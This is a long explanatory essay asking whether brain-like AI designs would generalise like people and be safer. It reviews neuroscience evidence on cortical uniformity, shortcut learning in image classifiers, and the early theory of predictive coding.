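# Do AI systems built like the human cortex generalise like people, and does that make them safer?

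## What does it mean to build an AI like the cortex?

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, two to four millimetres thick. People use it to perceive, move, speak and plan. In humans, about nine tenths of it is neocortex, which has six layers of cells and makes up roughly three quarters of the whole brain. Neuroscientists often mean just the neocortex when they write "cortex".

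The layers differ in the cells they contain and in where their fibres run. Layer four receives most of the input from outside the cortex, chiefly from the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Cells in layers two and three send fibres to other parts of the cortex, while many cells in layers five and six send theirs down to the thalamus, the brainstem and the spinal cord. The arrangement is much the same across the cortex, with some exceptions. In the primary motor cortex, for example, layer four is small or missing.

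Anatomists divide the cortical sheet into areas, each with its own connections and typical functions. Primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, handles signals from the eyes, and primary auditory cortex, at the side, handles sound. All these areas work with older structures beneath them, such as the basal ganglia, which help select actions, and the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and other drives.

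The similarity between distant patches of cortex led the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle to propose that all of it runs roughly the same algorithm on different inputs, a hypothesis called cortical uniformity. If that is right, a single learning method can handle faces, grammar and tennis, so AI researchers have an obvious reason to want it. Some also expect that a machine built this way would handle unfamiliar situations as people do, and that this would make it safer.

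### What people call neuromorphic

The usual word for copying the brain is "neuromorphic", and it covers at least six different things. The oldest is a kind of chip. The engineer Carver Mead coined the word in the late 1980s for circuits that use transistors at very low voltages, where current depends on voltage much as the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane does. Mead wanted to save energy, and he estimated that biology uses at least 10,000 times less of it to compute than digital logic does. *Neuromorphic algorithms for brain implants* describes how the term then spread to digital and mixed hardware and to software. In *What is neuromorphic about neuromorphic computing?*, Chakrabartty, Thakur and Andreou (2026) complain that the field still has no defining principle comparable to those of classical and quantum computing.

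Most neuromorphic chips pass spikes, brief pulses that a unit sends only when its activity crosses a threshold, and they keep memory beside the circuits that compute, so data doesn't have to move back and forth. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) lists local learning as another advantage. IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million artificial spiking neurons, and Intel's Hala Point system has over a billion, against more than 80 billion neurons in a human brain. The chip affects how much power a network draws, but it need not determine what the network has learned, because engineers can train a spiking network on ordinary computers and then load the finished connection strengths onto the chip. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* describes both this method and learning on the chip itself.

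Brain-like wiring concerns which units connect to which, and any computer can run a network wired this way. A designer might arrange a vision network in stages that correspond to successive visual areas, or add connections from later stages back to earlier ones.

An AI can resemble the cortex in its learning rule, which determines how its connections change. Engineers train standard networks by backpropagation, which measures the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to it. A Hebbian rule, which is more brain-like, uses only local information. It strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Intel's Loihi chip can apply rules of this kind as it runs, so a system can combine a brain-like rule with a brain-like chip, though neither requires the other.

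Researchers can also keep a network's architecture and change how it is trained. One option is human-like training experience, which means giving the network something closer to what a child sees and hears instead of millions of labelled photographs from the internet. Another is to adjust the network until its internal activity resembles brain recordings from people or animals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists this second approach among the ways neuroscience might help, because sharing the brain's internal representations might let machines learn from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar ones.

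In the most ambitious sense, building an AI like the cortex means building brain-like AGI, a future general AI that would learn and think by the same principles as the human brain. Steven Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) asks how people could use such a system safely, and treats this as an unsolved problem. *Neuromorphic AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, uses "neuromorphic" in nearly this sense, to mean an AI that takes most of its functions from the human brain and whose makers may understand those functions only well enough to simulate them.

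### Copying one brain

Whole brain emulation is a different project because it aims to reproduce a particular individual's brain, including what that individual has learned. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes it as building a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Researchers would record the activity of a living brain, slice and image it after death to trace its connections, and fit a model to both sets of data.

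They separate emulation from simulation with the case of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model simulates the diarist by matching their outputs, and may imitate their style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, since the diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none, because it would produce its answers for the same underlying reasons as the diarist.

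A small example of emulation appeared in March 2026, when the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. According to Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the emulation needed only the graph of connections, their strengths, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a very simple model of the single neuron. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives its size as over 125,000 neurons. Andregg reports 91 per cent "behavior accuracy", though the company's own account two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". Emulation is attractive because it doesn't require a general theory of what the brain computes, but for the same reason it reveals little about the cortex's algorithm, if there is one.

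None of the six neuromorphic designs copies an individual in this way. A spiking chip could run an emulation, as ordinary processors could, but it contains no one's wiring until someone loads an emulation onto it. Brain-like wiring and learning rules reproduce features typical of a species, and human-like training reproduces the kinds of experience people have rather than one person's past. Training on brain recordings comes closest, since the recordings may come from a single subject, but it only pushes a network of some other design towards matching part of that subject's brain activity. A brain-like AGI could learn the way humans do without having any particular person's memories.

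(Chip engineers have their own use of the word. When Chakrabartty and colleagues write of "neuromorphic emulation" they mean digital circuits that imitate spikes, and no particular brain comes into it.)

### A cow on a beach

Suppose an engineer trains two image classifiers on the same photographs, in which every cow stands on grass and no other picture contains grass. One classifier comes to rely on the animal's shape, the other on the green background. Both label every training photograph correctly. Researchers ordinarily test a classifier on photographs held back from the same collection, and both classifiers get all of those right too, because the cows in them also stand on grass. But only the first correctly labels a photograph of a cow on a beach.

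Generalisation is how a trained system behaves on cases it was not trained on. The held-back photographs and the beach photograph both test it, but the beach photograph is out-of-distribution, meaning it differs in kind from the training examples. A system's strategy is the features and steps it uses to reach an answer. The two classifiers had different strategies all along, but no accuracy score from the original collection could have revealed the difference.

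In 2018 Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested a real counterpart of this example by running photographs of cows through an image-recognition system. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reproduces their results. The system labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs taken by the sea, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow", though for one of the two they did include "mammal". Much stronger systems have since replaced that one, but the logic of the example does not depend on the network's age.

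Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call the grass strategy a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on standard tests but fails under other conditions. They point out that the grass classifier does generalise, but in a way nobody wanted, since it will confidently label an empty meadow "cow". One network they cite labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Context affects people too, and they react faster when an object appears where they expect it, but their accuracy drops much less when the usual setting is missing.

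Since both rules fit the photographs equally well, a learner must settle on one for some other reason, which is called its inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues show how much this bias can matter with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did well on new images laid out the same way, but fell to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to go by position. It was fully connected, with a separate connection for each position in the image. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have taken that shortcut, even with the same training images.

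They trace inductive bias to four sources: the architecture, the training data, the training goal, and the procedure that adjusts the connections. Including the data stretches the term a little if a bias is whatever shapes learning once the examples are fixed, but the four sources match the kinds of neuromorphic design. Brain-like wiring changes the architecture, human-like experience changes the data, recordings from brains change the goal, and a Hebbian rule changes the procedure. Running a finished network on a different chip should change none of them, so hardware alone is unlikely to make a machine generalise like a person.

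Differences in strategy also leave machines open to attack. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. The change to a photograph may be invisible to a person yet make the network's answer nonsensical. One explanation, which Geirhos and colleagues partly endorse, is that the alteration disturbs patterns that do help predict the label but that people ignore.

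Having a cortex does not guarantee that an animal will solve a task the way experimenters expect. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision. The experimenters had inferred from the rats' success that they were using colour, when they were in fact smelling the paint. Rats have a six-layered cortex, as all mammals do.

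### Three levels of likeness

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which two systems can be alike. In Mineault and colleagues' summary, the computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure and representations it uses to solve it, and the implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. The shape classifier and the grass classifier are assigned the same problem and may run on identical processors, but they differ at the algorithmic level. A spiking chip running the grass rule would resemble the brain in its implementation but not in its algorithm.

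A claim that a system "works like the brain" is incomplete until it names a level. Cortical uniformity is a claim about algorithms. Mead's chips resemble neurons in their physics, and a network that names objects as accurately as people do resembles people, so far, only in the problem it solves. Mineault and colleagues doubt that any one level would be enough for safety. They argue that detailed simulation of the physical brain is probably many years away and very expensive to run, while copying only the higher levels may leave out details that make human perception robust. Nobody knows yet which details those are.

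### The chain of claims

The argument that a cortex-like AI would be safer has five steps:

1. The cortex is uniform: all its parts run more or less the same algorithm.
2. That algorithm is general, so it can learn many kinds of task.
3. Engineers can copy it in a machine.
4. The copy generalises as people do, succeeding and failing on the same new cases.
5. This makes the machine safer.

Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. Even if the cortex is uniform, much of its range of abilities might come from the structures beneath it, or from wiring that evolution laid down before birth. Engineers might copy the algorithm faithfully but train it on material no child encounters, and get a system with strategies no person has. Learning many tasks is especially easy to confuse with generalising as people do. Large language models translate, write programs and answer questions about law,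 although nobody designed them as copies of the cortex. That range of abilities does not show whether they would make the same mistakes as a person.

Even people who take brain-like AI seriously disagree about whether it would be safer. Mineault and colleagues find humans an attractive model because they cope with conditions far from their past experience and can cooperate. But they concede that people also wage war and judge with bias, so they recommend copying only selected traits. LessWrong's page ranks neuromorphic AI as less safe than whole brain emulation, which would also copy human values, and less safe than AI designed from scratch, whose cleaner construction might allow theoretical guarantees. Byrnes sees the problem as lying outside the cortex. He argues that human desires, including compassion, trace back to a reward system centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that programmers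 who copied the brain's way of learning could replace that system with any reward they liked.

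## Does the whole cortex run one algorithm?

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle recorded from cells in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Cells stacked from the surface of the cortex to its base responded to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin, while cells a fraction of a millimetre to the side might respond to something else. Neuroscientists call such a stack a column. By 1978 he saw the neocortex as one small working part, or module, repeated over and over.

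That year Mountcastle hypothesised that "the processing function of neocortical modules is qualitatively similar in all neocortical regions". He added that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". In the same passage, reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, he concluded that working out how a module operates in one place would teach us something important about all the others.

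Mountcastle allowed for a good deal of variation. "Qualitatively similar" leaves room for differences of degree, and he thought that areas look slightly different because they connect to different things. Genes lay down those connections in a pattern that depends on the species and on each area's job. On this view, the motor cortex is motor because its fibres lead towards the muscles, and the visual cortex is visual because it receives signals from the eyes. He also distinguished his idea from the "equipotentiality" of the psychologist Karl Lashley, who had held that one part of the cortex can take over the work of another. Even if all areas process their input in the same way, genes and decades of experience may have made each one hard to replace in an adult.

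The popular version of the hypothesis comes from *On Intelligence*, a 2004 book by Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot. *How uniform is the neocortex?*, an essay that collects evidence for the hypothesis, quotes him at length. Hawkins stresses how alike the regions look and concludes that all of them carry out "a common function, a common algorithm", so that the brain sees and hears by the same process. The word "algorithm" is his. Mountcastle wrote only of processing, as The Information Philosopher points out, which can mean much less. An algorithm is a definite series of steps that a programmer could write down and run on another machine. Similar processing might mean only that every module gathers signals, combines them and passes on the result, which is true of most nervous tissue and would give an engineer nothing to copy.

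Strong uniformity is the claim that every patch of neocortex runs an identical procedure, and that only the inputs and outputs differ. Weak uniformity is the claim that all areas run one procedure, but with settings that may vary by area, such as the mix of cells, the rate of learning and the tendency to hold on to a signal. Genes may fix some of these settings in advance. Engineers do something similar when they train the same kind of network for two jobs but make it larger for one. The rival view is that different areas run different algorithms. Nobody can observe an algorithm directly, so the evidence comes from the structure of the tissue and from what it does when it receives unusual input.

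### The same cells in different proportions

Anatomists have known for over a century that the cortex looks similar throughout but varies somewhat from area to area. Korbinian Brodmann divided it into 52 areas by the size, density and distribution of the neurons in its layers. *Proteomic features of gray matter layers and superficial white matter*, a 2024 study of the rhesus monkey, describes the neocortex as "relatively uniform-appearing" but lists cells, fibres and connections among the features that differ between areas.

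Much of this variation is orderly. Some studies of the human cortex count more than 170 areas, but *A Protocol for Cortical Type Analysis of the Human Neocortex* explains that anatomists can sort them into a few types according to how elaborate their layers are. The simplest types border older tissue, such as the hippocampus and the olfactory cortex, which has about three layers. The types gradually become more elaborate, up to areas with six distinct layers and, in primary visual cortex, several subdivisions of layer four. This gradual change looks more like variation on one plan than a set of separate designs. But it is weak evidence that the areas share an algorithm, because the hippocampus is at the simple end of the same gradient and most researchers think it does a quite different job, storing and retrieving memories.

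In *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, Jorstad, Close and colleagues (2023) measured which genes were active in more than 1.1 million cell nuclei from eight cortical areas of five people who had died. They grouped the nuclei by similarity into 24 broad classes of cell and found every class in all eight areas. The primary motor cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner face of the hemisphere, both contain the kind of cell that makes up layer four elsewhere, even though neither has a visible layer four. The absence of that layer is the standard exception to the cortex's uniform structure, so this finding makes the exception smaller.

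The proportions of cell types, however, differ between areas. Those layer-four cells make up about 3 per cent of excitatory neurons (the ones that raise activity in the cells they connect to) in some areas and 30 per cent in others. A much rarer kind, which sends fibres out of the cortex towards the brainstem and spinal cord, ranges from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Most of these proportions change gradually from the front of the brain to the back, so neighbouring areas resemble each other most.

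Primary visual cortex is an exception to this trend. Its ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons is more than twice that of the other areas, and it contains several finer types of cell that Jorstad and colleagues found nowhere else. Theories of cortical circuits rely heavily on experiments in this area, which neuroscientists know best but which may be a poor guide to the rest of the cortex.

Strong uniformity is inconsistent with these numbers unless the differences don't affect what the tissue does, which is hard to believe of a fifty-fold change. Weak uniformity fits them well, because a changed proportion could be one of the local settings it allows.

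Palmer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality*, looked for the gene regulation behind the differences between cortical regions. They profiled nine regions from six donors and kept about 1.7 million nuclei, recording which genes were active and which stretches of DNA were accessible in each. They also sorted the nuclei into 24 classes, but within a class, gene activity differed between regions, most of all in the excitatory cells that connect parts of the cortex with one another.

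Two of the patterns Palmer and colleagues found are directly relevant to the idea of settings. Several families of receptors, the proteins through which a neuron detects chemical signals from its neighbours, have a different component in the sensory areas than in the areas furthest removed from the senses. The proteins that control calcium inside neurons also change from the front of the cortex to the back. Calcium helps to trigger the strengthening or weakening of connections, so an area with different calcium machinery may learn at a different rate or under different conditions. Palmer and colleagues say these differences may affect plasticity, the capacity of connections to change, among other things. They measured gene activity, not learning, so nobody can yet work out a learning rule from their atlas.

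A list of cell types also leaves out how the cells are connected, which matters just as the same transistors can make a radio or a calculator depending on how they are wired. *Rabies virus-based barcoded neuroanatomy resolved by single-cell RNA and in situ sequencing* describes a method that identifies both a neuron's type and the places it connects to, and applies it to the mouse. Neurons of one broad class, in the middle layers, sent their fibres to a visual area if they lay towards the side of the brain, and to the retrosplenial cortex if they lay nearer the midline. A different mix of finer types in the two places doesn't explain this, because cells of the same fine type connected to different targets depending on where they were. This is roughly what Mountcastle would have expected, with the same cells everywhere and connections that depend on the area.

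### The case for many computations

The best-known attack on the idea that the whole cortex runs one algorithm is a short article in *Science* (2014) by the psychologist Gary Marcus, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and the computer scientist Tom Dean. In a longer paper, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), they point out that neuroscientists had discussed a single "canonical" cortical computation for about forty years without agreeing on what it was. They saw little evidence that any uniform design could account for the range of abilities of simple mammals, let alone for language.

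Their alternative is a set of distinct operations, something like the basic instructions built into a computer's processor. Sensory areas might be rich in circuits that recognise patterns by combining simple features into complex ones. Motor areas might specialise in ordering actions and in converting between coordinates, as the brain must when it turns the position of a cup on the retina into an arm movement. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, might hold items in working memory and perform what they call variable binding, the temporary attachment of a value to a role. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a listener must attach "dog" to the role of subject and "cat" to the role of object, and must be able to swap them. Recognising dogs and cats is not enough, however well the listener does it. They present this list of operations as a guess and call for a better one.

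The claim that uniform designs cannot reach language is less persuasive now that artificial networks with a single general design have learned to translate and write programs, although their success is only indirect evidence about the cortex. The lack of agreement on a canonical computation is weak evidence that none exists, since scientists also fail to agree about things that are merely hard to measure. The anatomical part of the argument is stronger because it concerns local wiring and not just which cells are present.

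Marcus and colleagues report that the dominant local connections in the motor cortex run downwards, from layer two to layer five. The primary sensory areas have prominent upward connections, from layer four to layers two and three. Excitatory cells in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the small protrusions where other cells make contact, as excitatory cells in the primary visual areas. Neurons in the frontal cortex are also much more likely to excite one another in loops. Most excitatory connections in the cortex weaken briefly when they fire several times in a row, but some in the frontal cortex grow stronger.

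It is tempting to file all of these under "settings", and a little mathematics shows both why that works and why it should make people uneasy. Take a group of neurons whose activity *r* fades with a time constant τ, and which excite one another with strength *w*. Once the input stops, their activity obeys

τ d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + *wr*

and so it dies away with a time constant of τ/(1 − *w*). Let τ be 20 milliseconds. If *w* is 0.5, the activity fades with a time constant of 40 milliseconds, and the group responds to whatever has just arrived and forgets it. If *w* is 0.98, the time constant is a full second. At *w* = 1 the activity doesn't fade at all, and the group has become a memory.

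Real circuits are far more complicated than this equation, but the same point applies to them. One equation with one adjustable number describes both a filter for incoming signals and a store for past ones. Someone who favours uniformity can fairly say that the two areas run the same procedure, while someone who sides with Marcus can just as fairly say that filtering and remembering are different computations. As Marcus and colleagues note, activity in frontal areas tends to persist longer, and to depend less on the immediate stimulus, than activity in primary sensory areas.

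They also explain how a cortex that looks uniform under the microscope could still vary from area to area. Genes might build the same template of layers and cell shapes everywhere, then guide the "last mile" of wiring differently in each area. In one area, layer-five cells bearing a certain molecular tag might connect only to cells with a matching tag. In another, cells of the same shape might connect by a Hebbian rule. The areas would then learn differently, which would make the distinction between one algorithm and several a real one. They present this as a hypothesis. The newer atlases make it a little more plausible by showing that cells of one class use different genes in different places, but they do not show that those genes guide local connections.

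Some of this difference exists before birth. Palmer and colleagues compared the genes that mark a region in their adult tissue with those that mark the same region in the developing human brain, and found an overlap of 5 to 15 per cent. One of the shared genes, NR2F1, helps lay out the cortical map. When researchers delete it from the developing cortex of a mouse, the frontal areas expand and the sensory areas shrink. The low overlap could mean that experience produces most of the adult differences, or that genes produce them later, independently of experience. A gene that affects an area's position and size does not necessarily determine what algorithm the area runs.

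Columns are a separate problem for Mountcastle, who proposed the column as the repeated module. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams titled a 2005 article *The cortical column: a structure without a function*. Marcus and colleagues draw on it to discuss ocular dominance columns, the alternating stripes of visual cortex that respond mainly to the left eye or mainly to the right. Most of the cortex lacks these stripes, and some species have them while close relatives do not. A structure is unlikely to be the basic unit of computation if related animals manage without it. Even where columns are obvious, they vary. In rodents, each whisker has its own column in the touch area, and the columns at one end of the set have two and a half times as many neurons as those at the other.

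This is evidence against the column as a standard unit, but much weaker evidence against a common algorithm, which could run in a continuous sheet of cells with no borders between units.

### A rhythm in every layer

Anatomy shows how neurons are arranged but not what they are doing, so more recent research looks for uniformity in the electrical activity of living cortex. Researchers push a thin probe with contacts at many depths straight down through the tissue and record the local field potential, the summed electrical signal of the cells near each contact. They then measure how strongly the signal oscillates at different frequencies in each layer.

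Mendoza-Halliday, Major and colleagues (2024), in *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, measured electrical oscillations across the layers of 14 cortical areas in macaque monkeys and compared the results with data from marmosets, mice and humans. They reported that, throughout, fast oscillations (75 to 150 cycles a second) were strongest in the upper layers and slow ones (10 to 19 cycles a second) in the lower layers, with the two gradients crossing at about layer four. The pattern attracted interest because fast rhythms are hypothesised to carry signals forward from the senses, and slow rhythms to carry signals back from higher areas. If every area separated signals this way, that would resemble a common algorithm much more than a shared set of cell types does. Predictive coding, one candidate algorithm, depends on signals travelling in both directions.

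A second group tested the claim on recordings from monkeys' primary visual cortex and two auditory regions, chosen because anatomists already know the layers there well. In *Is there a ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, Mackey, Duecker and colleagues (2024) could measure the pattern in only 61 to 64 per cent of their recordings, and they concluded that it was common but by no means universal. The crossing point marked layer four correctly in only 29 to 33 per cent. When the critique appeared in *Nature Neuroscience*, The Transmitter's *Dispute erupts over universal cortical brain-wave claim* reported that the original team's software found layer four 40 per cent of the time in the auditory belt (the area surrounding primary auditory cortex), 32 per cent in primary auditory cortex and 8 per cent in visual cortex.

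The first team then asked for the critics' data and analysed it. In *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif across independent studies*, Major, Abdaltawab and colleagues (2025) found the pattern in 42 of the 64 recordings, or 66 per cent, against 61 per cent in their own original data. With revised software the figures rose to 78 and 80 per cent, and the software detected no pattern in random noise or in recordings with the layers shuffled. They also objected to how their critics had located layer four. Mackey and colleagues had inferred its position from the flow of electrical current, whereas the first team had made tiny lesions along the probe's path and later found them under the microscope. In 18 recordings checked by anatomy, the revised software placed layer four within a tenth of a millimetre of its true centre on average.

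The two sides found the pattern in nearly the same share of recordings, between 61 and 66 per cent, but they disagree about how to interpret it. A pattern that shows up in two recordings out of three could be universal but hard to detect, because probes go in at an angle and signals are noisy, or it could be common, with real exceptions. In the reanalysis the pattern appeared in 65 per cent of recordings from primary auditory cortex, 67 per cent from visual cortex and 64 per cent from the auditory belt. This favours the first explanation, because the rates ought to vary more if some areas lacked the pattern. But there were only 14 to 26 recordings for each area, and three sensory regions are a narrow test of a claim about the whole cortex. Outside researchers who spoke to The Transmitter were split. Aitor Morales-Gregorio of Charles University thought that the pattern might well exist but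 that the 2024 paper had been far too optimistic about how general it was, while Sander van Bree of the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences judged that it stood up to scrutiny.

Even if the first team is entirely right, a shared pattern of oscillation would not show that the whole cortex runs one algorithm. Diego Mendoza-Halliday, who led the 2024 study, told the magazine that a pattern so well preserved must reflect a mechanism common to all cortical areas. Perhaps it does, but a mechanism belongs to what David Marr called the implementation level, which is below the level of algorithms. Across the cortex, the layers contain similar cells with similar connections to the thalamus and to each other, so different areas may well oscillate in similar ways whatever they are computing.

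### Sending vision to the auditory cortex

Experiments that change a cortical area's input test Mountcastle's idea more directly. If an area's connections determine its function, an auditory area that receives signals from the eyes should learn to process visual information.

Mriganka Sur and his collaborators rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex in newborn ferrets, whose brains are still immature. They removed the normal destinations of the fibres growing from the eye and cut off the supply of signals from the ears to the auditory relay in the thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grew into the vacant relay, which sent its signals on to the primary auditory cortex as usual. When the animals matured, cells in their auditory cortex responded to visual stimuli, and many responded most strongly to lines of a particular orientation, as cells in visual cortex do.

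The result is evidence for uniformity, at least between these two areas. *How uniform is the neocortex?* treats it as a sign that different cortical regions can all do general-purpose processing, and calls it "pretty compelling". Marcus and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The rewired cortex kept some of its original properties, its anatomy changed only in part, and the vision it supported had defects. Both areas are primary sensory areas, which may share a pattern-recognising design that the frontal cortex lacks. The surgery also relied on chemical signals that guide growing fibres. The visual and auditory systems share some of these signals, and the same method might fail for an area with different ones. They noted that, by 2014, nobody seemed to have successfully rerouted vision to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex.

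That last observation is weaker than it looks because it doesn't show how many people had tried. The ferret surgery works because each primary sensory area has its own relay in the thalamus, whose inputs surgeons can replace, but the prefrontal cortex has no equivalent pathway from a sense organ. There may be no known way to do the experiment that would best separate the two views.

*How uniform is the neocortex?* raises an objection that applies even to the successful cases. Stem cells start out alike and become skin or muscle depending on the signals around them. Cortical tissue might similarly hold several ready-made programs, with visual input switching on the visual one. A shared origin would then not show that cortical areas run the same algorithm, just as it doesn't for skin and muscle. The essay also cites an experiment in which kittens that saw only horizontal edges early in life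 could not make out vertical ones later. This shows that the visual cortex needs experience, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a specialised visual program might need experience to mature just as much as a general learner would.

A better test is to give the cortex a task that evolution can't have prepared it for. Blind people read Braille with the help of their visual cortex, though reading by touch is far too recent for evolution to have set aside a circuit for it. Some also use visual cortex to find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes, well enough to judge the density and texture of objects. Others have learned to "see" with their tongues, through devices that turn a camera's picture into a pattern of stimulation.

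The usual reply is that cases like these reveal abilities the tissue had all along. Reading Braille depends on recognising small shapes, and echolocation on working out where things are. Perhaps the visual cortex of sighted people already analyses shape and position whichever sense supplies them, and vision normally masks the fainter signals from touch and hearing. Blindness would then strengthen an existing ability rather than give the area a new one.

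The two explanations make different predictions about timing and limits. If sighted adults wore a blindfold and their visual cortex began to respond to touch within days, the pathways must have existed beforehand, because long fibres don't grow across the brain that quickly. A general learner should also be able to learn tasks unrelated to space if it gets the right input, whereas tissue predisposed to process shapes should do well at shapes and badly at everything else. Until experiments settle these points, the evidence from blindness supports the idea that cortical areas are less tied to one sense than their names imply, but it doesn't show that any area can learn anything.

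The ferret results are harder to explain with this reply, since hearing involves no lines at particular angles. However, some cells in a normal auditory cortex respond to tones that rise or fall at a certain rate, and a rising tone is a slanted line when pitch is plotted against time. The auditory cortex may already have had an operation suited to its new task. If so, the result shows that hearing and vision share a computation, but not that planning or grammar shares it.

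*How uniform is the neocortex?* describes a man whose surgeons removed the left half of his brain when he was five. He grew up with above-average intelligence, finished college and held steady jobs. According to the essay, the right half must have taken on the functions of the left, above all language, most of which the left hemisphere handles in most adults.

This shows how flexible a young brain can be, but it is weak evidence that the whole cortex runs one algorithm, because the two hemispheres are near mirror images. The right half has its own frontal areas, auditory cortex and counterparts to the language regions on the left. When it takes over, each function may move to the matching area on the other side, where the tissue has the same cells and much the same wiring. The recovery is therefore also consistent with every area running a different algorithm. It would be much harder to reconcile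 that view with a child who lost the frontal lobes on both sides and whose visual cortex learned to plan.

Genetics also supplies an argument for a single algorithm. A reader who commented on a survey about uniformity observed that when people lose one narrow mental ability, such as the use of nouns, the cause is almost always an injury. If genes wrote specific cognitive programs, the reader argued, mutations should delete them one at a time in otherwise healthy young people. But some people with normal eyesight and no brain injury never learn to recognise faces, and the condition can run in families. These cases give little support to either side, because a faulty connection to one area would have the same effect as a faulty program inside it.

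### Asking the neuroscientists

For *Survey on cortical uniformity*, Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos wrote to 135 invited speakers from two neuroscience conferences, held in 2019 and 2021, to find out whether the field has a majority opinion. Six replied.

Respondents chose between two opposed statements on each of three questions. On structure, one agreed that a few simple neural structures, repeated in a similar arrangement, could model the entire cortex, while three preferred the statement that each area has its own set of computationally distinct building blocks. On genes, one thought that the genome directly encodes a different way of processing for each area, while four thought that it specifies only the areas' location, extent and general connections. On method, all six chose the statement that even a rough understanding of the neocortex will require an in-depth study of every area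 over the statement that understanding one area would give an almost complete picture of the rest.

The totals for the first two questions are below six. At least one expert commented instead of choosing, and one objected that neither question fitted the view that areas differentiate as they develop.

A calculation in the comments beneath the survey uses these counts to estimate the probability that most of a group of 100 experts would back each statement. It first treats every possible share *p* of experts who favour a statement as equally likely. After *a* votes for the statement and *b* against, the distribution of *p* becomes Beta(1 + *a*, 1 + *b*). The question about structure had one vote for and three against, which gives Beta(2, 4) and a probability of about 0.19 that most would back the simple repeated structure. The probability is 0.12 that most would say the genome encodes different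 processing, and 0.99 that most would say every area needs its own study.

The six respondents were the 4 per cent who answered an unsolicited questionnaire, so they weren't a random sample. The other 129 may have found the questions badly posed, uninteresting or too easy. The unanimous answer that each area needs close study counts against strong uniformity at most. A neuroscientist who believed firmly in weak uniformity would probably give the same answer, because each area's connections and settings would still need working out one by one. The answers might hint that people can combine the two positions, believing that areas end up different although the genome does not spell out the differences, but six replies are far too few to show that neuroscientists in general think so.

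### One procedure, many settings

Weak uniformity fits the evidence better than strong uniformity does, and it fits the sensory areas best. Researchers have found the same classes of cells across those areas, a recurring electrical pattern and, in the ferrets, an exchange of function. The support is thinner for the frontal areas. They contain the same broad classes of cells, but their local wiring differs from that of the sensory areas in more than proportions, and nobody has shown that one can be made into the other. Extending the hypothesis from sight and hearing to planning and grammar is, for now, extrapolation.

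Weak uniformity also succeeds partly because it is hard to refute. A single procedure with enough adjustable settings can imitate almost any collection of procedures, so the claim stops meaning much. Marcus and colleagues describe a theoretical model in which a randomly wired network stays the same for every task and only its output connections are tuned. Tuning those connections lets the network compute a wide range of different functions. The question of whether this is one algorithm or many has a useful answer only if it specifies what stays constant.

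For someone who wants to build a machine, the learning rule is the most important thing for cortical areas to have in common. Two areas that change their connections by the same rule can still end up doing very different things because they receive different signals, and an engineer would need to discover the rule only once. If the rule itself differs, with frontal cells strengthening their connections under conditions in which visual cells would weaken them, the engineer has several rules to discover. Researchers could test this directly by taking cells of one class from several areas of the same brain, driving them with identical patterns of activity and comparing how their connections change. Palmer and colleagues report differences in calcium machinery that make the experiment worth doing but don't settle its outcome.

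The settings also matter because they are part of a learner's inductive bias. They include how long an area holds a signal, how many inputs each cell collects and which areas connect to which. The argument from a uniform cortex to a safer machine therefore depends on them as well as on the common algorithm. Someone could copy the cortical learning rule perfectly, choose the wrong settings, and get a machine that learns readily but generalises differently from people after seeing the same photographs of cows.

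## If there is a common algorithm, what might it be?

A complete description of an algorithm shared by the whole cortex would state which signals an area receives, what it computes from them and how its connections change afterwards. The main proposals overlap, and some cover only part of this.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of the retina, according to *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025). Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so the eye can send the brain less information by sending only the difference between each point's brightness and the brightness predicted from its surroundings. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard extended the idea to the visual cortex in a 1999 article in *Nature Neuroscience*. In their model, each area holds an estimate of what is in the scene and uses it to predict the activity of the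 area below. The lower area sends back only the prediction error, the part of its activity that the prediction missed.

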